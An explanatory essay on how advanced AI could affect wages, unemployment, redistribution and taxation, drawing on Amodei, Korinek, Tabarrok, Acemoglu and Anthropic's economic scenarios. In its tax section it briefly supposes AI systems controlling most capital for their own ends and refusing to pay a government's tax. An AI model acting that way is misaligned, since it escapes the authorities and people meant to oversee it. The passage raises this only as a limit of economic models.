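In January 2026 Amodei objected that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with them not worthwhile. In the example, the AI saves three minutes on each visit a person makes. If it spends one of those minutes instructing the person and checking the work, the most the person can earn falls from $10 an hour to $6.67. If it spends all three, it gains nothing from the trade. An AI a hundred times as fast would save only 1.8 seconds a visit, so two seconds of supervision would outweigh the saving.

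The arithmetic is right, but it depends on supervision taking as long as before while everything else speeds up. An AI that makes visits a hundred times as fast can probably also write instructions and check notes faster, and if those speed up by the same factor, the trade is as worthwhile as before. The AI can also do other work while it waits for a human to answer, and it can explain the job once and let the person make a thousand visits.

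The objection is stronger for costs that don't fall with the price of AI. Suppose that payroll and insurance add 10 cents to each visit by a person. This hardly matters if a visit by AI costs $5, but if it costs 5 cents, the person can't compete even by working for nothing. So transaction costs matter most where AI is already very cheap, and wages there would be tiny even without them. Amodei adds that human wages "may be very low", which is the stronger part of his objection.

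Transaction costs between people and AI also don't stop people from trading with one another. People whom AI has no reason to hire could still teach, feed and nurse each other, much as in Restrepo's zone without AI, but they would need housing and food.

### What the answer depends on

Whether human labor would still pay well depends partly on whether compute stays scarce. The blogger Steve Newman, in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, asked why anyone who cared only about output would spend resources on feeding people when they could build more chip factories. Smith expects a limit mainly because of Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman replied that the world could still build more factories, or older kinds, despite the expense, and Smith agreed. Smith wrote that long-run scarcity "depends on technological considerations", and his fallback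 was a legal cap on the energy that data centers use. The best-known case for well-paid human work therefore relies on either an unproven physical limit or a cap that has not been enacted.

Another question is whether people and AI need the same things. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but it didn't save them. Smith writes that their feed had become cheaper, but they took up city land and human labor that were worth more elsewhere. People, like AI, need energy and land. Smith worries that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford food. But he expects governments to step in first, and people, unlike horses, can vote and own property.

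Models that include a fixed resource predict worse outcomes for workers. When Korinek and Suh add one that receives a tenth of national income, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. Restrepo concedes that his argument about the zone without AI fails if the zone has to compete for land and energy. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that the total of wages and land income would still rise. Landowners would benefit from that, but tenants could face both lower wages and higher rents.

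The last point of dispute is how much buyers will pay to have a human do the work. If a patient will pay $30 for a visit from a person, the 5-cent visit from an AI doesn't set the price, because it's a different product. People still follow human chess players decades after computers overtook them. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society reserves for people, such as that of priests and judges, and find that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything.

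Some of this demand for human workers may not last. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from much better AI care because it "lacks the human touch". A moral rule that only a person may sentence a defendant is more likely to last, because it doesn't depend on who does the job better. But a country needs only so many judges, and Amodei says the task is to find work for nearly everyone. The customers also need money. If most income goes to the owners of compute, people who earn a living by selling human company will depend on how much of it those owners want to buy.

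## Would taxes and transfers be enough?

Even if wages collapse, a market economy might still work if the government taxed the people who gain from AI and paid the people who lose. Firms would keep competing, and prices would still determine what gets made. Amodei's new economic system would then amount to a much bigger welfare state.

The usual case for taxes and transfers is that if the economy grows enough, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, argue that economists who stop there set themselves too easy a goal, because they should also explain how the compensation would happen. That depends on how much money it would take and whether governments could collect it.

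### Anthropic's three scenarios

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which models the US economy up to 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, Amodei's company, though they say it doesn't necessarily represent the company's views.

They treat the economy as a huge number of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. A scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect by 2030, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how often it works alone, and how many new tasks appear for people. In the model, AI directly affects only knowledge work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of workers. People who lose those jobs take time to find others, for example as electricians.

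In the extreme scenario, AI can affect half of all tasks and people use it 60% of the time, so it affects 30% of tasks. It does 90% of those alone, and no new tasks appear for people. The results for 2030 follow, with GDP and wages compared to an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
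| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Wages, knowledge workers | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages, other workers | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei forecast in 2025. Even in that scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. Suppose the economy would have produced $100 without AI, of which workers would have received $60. In the extreme scenario it produces $132.40 and workers get 45.2% of that, or about $60. The income of capital owners rises from $40 to about $73, so they receive the whole gain.

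The two changes cancel out partly because of how fast Korinek and colleagues assume investors can add capital, such as data centers. If capital expands much more slowly, GDP rises by 21.3%, labor's share falls to 41.2%, and workers get only about $50. If investors can add as much as they like at the usual rate of return, workers get about $70. The assumption Korinek and colleagues chose is between these two cases.

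Knowledge workers' combined pay also falls by 31%, which the total doesn't reflect because other workers gain nearly as much as knowledge workers lose. Making up the loss would take about $12 of the $132.40, or 9% of GDP, roughly what the US spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Korinek and colleagues write that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent, and that when Chinese imports hurt some American regions, compensation mostly didn't happen on its own.

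Compensating workers would be hardest if AI replaced many of them without being much better at the work. In one such case, GDP rises by only 7.2%, and protecting knowledge workers' income would take 84% of the gain.

The authors don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out the effect of layoffs on demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, which can lead to more layoffs. The model assumes that everyone who changes occupation immediately earns the going wage in the new one, so it understates individuals' losses from displacement. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the model to the public, reports that some outside reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others felt the modest one understated what the data already show.

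The model's most important limit here is that it doesn't test Amodei's long-run claim, which is about an economy where physical jobs have gone as well as office jobs. Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only about 27% of tasks alone, and the model excludes rapid advances in robotics. Workers who lose office jobs can still move into physical jobs, where wages are rising fast.

### Tabarrok's case for growth

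The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks compensating workers will be much more affordable than people fear. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he summarizes a paper in which he asks how much money would keep workers' total income where it would have been without AI.

In one of his cases, which follows Amodei, the economy grows 10% a year instead of 2%, and labor's share falls from 60% to 22.9%. After ten years the economy is about 2.13 times as large as it would have been, so workers need only 60% ÷ 2.13, or about 28.2% of GDP, to be as well off as they would have been. They get 22.9%, so a transfer of 5.3% of GDP closes the gap.

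The result depends heavily on growth. If labor's share fell just as far but the economy grew 5% a year, workers would need about 45% of GDP and the transfer would be 22%. Tabarrok accepts that redistribution becomes very difficult if labor's share collapses while growth stays ordinary.

His method also gives a rough estimate for the world Amodei has in mind, in which labor earns nothing. If the economy still grew 10% a year, replacing what workers would have earned would take 28% of GDP after ten years, 13% after twenty and 6% after thirty. So compensating workers gets easier with time, provided the growth lasts and the government can tax it.

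But everyone who once lived by working would then share 6% of national income. They could buy as much as they would have without AI, at least of the things AI makes cheaper, though the owners of capital would outbid them for land. Many people would not consider that full compensation.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's scenarios. He ran the model for ten years and found that only the modest scenario required any net transfer to workers as a whole. The original analysis stopped at 2030 largely because the model leaves out robotics, and his run extends well past that, into years when robots might start to threaten the jobs that people had moved into.

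Tabarrok also disputes how hard it would be to compensate knowledge workers. He argues that a retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse, because a young person can go into nursing instead of accounting. This is a good point over a decade. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, or roughly a quarter in ten years. But in the extreme scenario, knowledge jobs fall by 21.5% in three and a half years, and only about 9% of workers would retire in that time. Tabarrok admits that retirements and young people's career choices don't help much by 2030.

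Part of the compensation could come from shifting taxes from wages to consumption. Tabarrok estimates that at a labor share of 45%, workers also account for about 45% of consumption. If the government replaces $1 of payroll tax with $1 of consumption tax, workers save $1 in payroll tax and pay 45 cents more in consumption tax. Shifting taxes worth 5% of GDP would therefore leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP. But much of that gain would go to people like the electrician whose pay has risen by a third, and an analyst who has lost her job has no payroll tax to cut. Tabarrok agrees that unemployed people would still need payments.

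As evidence that governments can move money on this scale, he cites US unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, and Britain's compensation to slaveowners after abolition, at roughly 5%. Neither program responded to new technology, so they don't contradict the claim that there is no precedent. Both were also smaller than 9% of GDP, and Britain paid only once. The British example is awkward for optimists because the money went to property owners with political influence, which Amodei fears displaced workers will lose.

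### Collecting the money

Governments would also need something to tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that rich countries rely heavily on taxing labor income, which could shrink just when more people need help. US taxes come to about 25% of GDP. In Tabarrok's Amodei case, labor's share is 22.9%, so even a 100% tax on wages would raise a smaller share of GDP than US taxes do now. The economy would be much bigger, so a government whose spending grew more slowly than GDP could manage with a smaller share of it, but would still have to raise most of its revenue from sources other than wages.

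Like Tabarrok, Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes. They estimate that the US would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its current revenue. People pay a consumption tax wherever their money came from, so it also taxes those who live off existing wealth. With a new 37.5% tax on purchases, $100,000 of savings buys only what about $73,000 would have bought before. The tax doesn't discourage saving as long as the rate stays constant, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Its weakness is that it takes from a retired teacher's savings as well as a billionaire's, so it redistributes only if the government pays the revenue back to everyone.

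Amodei suggested a token tax in 2025. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens that consumers use but exempt those that businesses use in production, because taxing production makes the economy less efficient. Their tax would be narrower than a levy on all the revenue AI companies earn from their models.

Consumption taxes stop working if hardly any of the output goes to human consumption. This could happen if AI systems controlled most of the capital and used it for their own ends, or if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. A higher tax gives people more to spend now but leaves less capital to grow and tax later. In their simplest model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. If people care more about keeping their consumption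 steady and AI capital earns 20% a year, the best rate rises to about 11%.

These rates apply only if a government can still tax whoever controls the AI, which is a large assumption if Amodei is right about leverage. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the government chooses the rate and the AI system pays it, so the model can't show what would happen if the system refused.

### How much will AI change?

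This planning may be premature. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to have a much smaller effect over the next decade than Amodei does. In 2024 he estimated that it would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by only 0.66% over ten years.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lays out his calculation. AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, and doing so would cut costs by 27%. He then multiplies by an adjusted labor share of 53.5%:

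0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% into the same formula and got 6.8%, about ten times as much. So the dispute is about the inputs, some of which can change quickly as AI improves.

In July 2026 Acemoglu told Cowen he would raise his numbers "a little bit, but not radically", according to Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026). He said AI models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications most firms need had developed slowly. But he said AI agents might change this within two or three years.

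That month he also published an essay, presented in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), predicting that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. One of his examples is speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got little benefit from the technology for the next two decades.

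In October, Acemoglu called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in a post that Gans (2026) reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. He told Cowen that automation reduces labor's share of income but need not reduce wages, as long as new tasks appear for people. He credits new tasks with much of the wage growth after the Second World War. His most important disagreement with Amodei is probably about these new tasks, which Amodei expects AI to do as well. Anthropic's extreme scenario assumes that no new tasks appear.

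He would rather change what companies build than compensate people afterwards. He wants more AI that helps nurses or electricians do things they couldn't do before, and he would tax labor and capital at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood agree that steering technology towards helping workers could be useful, but they cite research finding that it becomes ineffective once labor has lost most of its value. So steering might delay the world Amodei describes, but would help little after that.

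In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Tawil (2026) sorts the people arguing about AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed", including Amodei and Korinek, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within about a decade. The "patient", including Acemoglu, expect the change to take several decades or longer. The "excited", including the investor Marc Andreessen, think AI will create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates.

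Tawil traces their disagreement to how soon AI will do most work tasks reliably at real firms and how strongly it will create new jobs. Someone in the patient camp could accept Amodei's long-run claim but expect it to come true later. The excited camp's view conflicts more directly with that claim.

Some of the patient camp's evidence is now out of date. In April, Tawil cited AI's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which leading models had scored under 1% in March. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted. The argument about slow adoption has held up better. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau data showing that only 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, though these firms employed 32% of workers.

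### What the jobs data show so far

The clearest sign of job losses is among young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford preprint by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, compares employment across age groups and occupations since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to Tawil, the November 2025 version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 16% in relative terms, while employment of older workers and employment in occupations with little exposure had not changed.

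The 16% decline is relative to a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 16% of those jobs disappeared. For example, the relative decline would be 16% if employment rose 10% in the comparison group and fell 7.6% among young people in exposed jobs. Tawil notes that other reputable researchers dispute whether AI has affected the labor market. McCrory similarly finds weaker hiring of young people but no material rise in overall unemployment.

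This pattern fits Amodei's entry-level forecast better than his long-run claim. If experienced workers are keeping their jobs, AI is not yet a general substitute for human labor. The data also provide little evidence about which of Anthropic's three scenarios is coming true. Small effects today are consistent with all three, because they start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027.

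### Three meanings of "a new economic system"

Amodei has never precisely defined what he means by a new economic system, and it could be a market economy with much larger transfers. Tabarrok makes a decent case that a fast-growing economy could afford those transfers, but he doesn't show that the people in charge would keep paying for them. In 2024, Amodei expressed doubts about universal basic income, which suggests that he had something bigger in mind.

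A new system could also mean that everyone owns some of the capital. Korinek and Lockwood support doing this through sovereign wealth funds or by giving every citizen shares in AI companies. They see it partly as insurance, because the shares would pay most if AI took over most of the economy. In Tabarrok's Amodei case, capital receives about 77% of GDP, so a public fund that owned 7% of capital would earn roughly the 5.3% of GDP that workers need. If labor earned nothing, the fund would have to own about 28%.

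Owning shares gives people a claim that doesn't depend on a new vote every year, although a government could still tax or seize the shares. The public has to acquire them early, while they are affordable. Anthropic's proposed universal capital accounts follow this logic, but small accounts would fall far short of 28% within a decade.

The most radical meaning of "a new economic system" is that something other than markets would decide what gets made and who receives it. Amodei's 2024 idea of an economy run by AI systems fits this meaning, and perhaps Whuffie points do too. Korinek and Lockwood come closest when they imagine AI systems making most investment decisions, but they still treat the problem as one of taxation, and people would spend the proceeds in ordinary markets. None of these economists asks whether markets would still allocate resources well in such an economy. Amodei doesn't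 raise the question in his June 2026 proposals either, since they would all leave markets in place.
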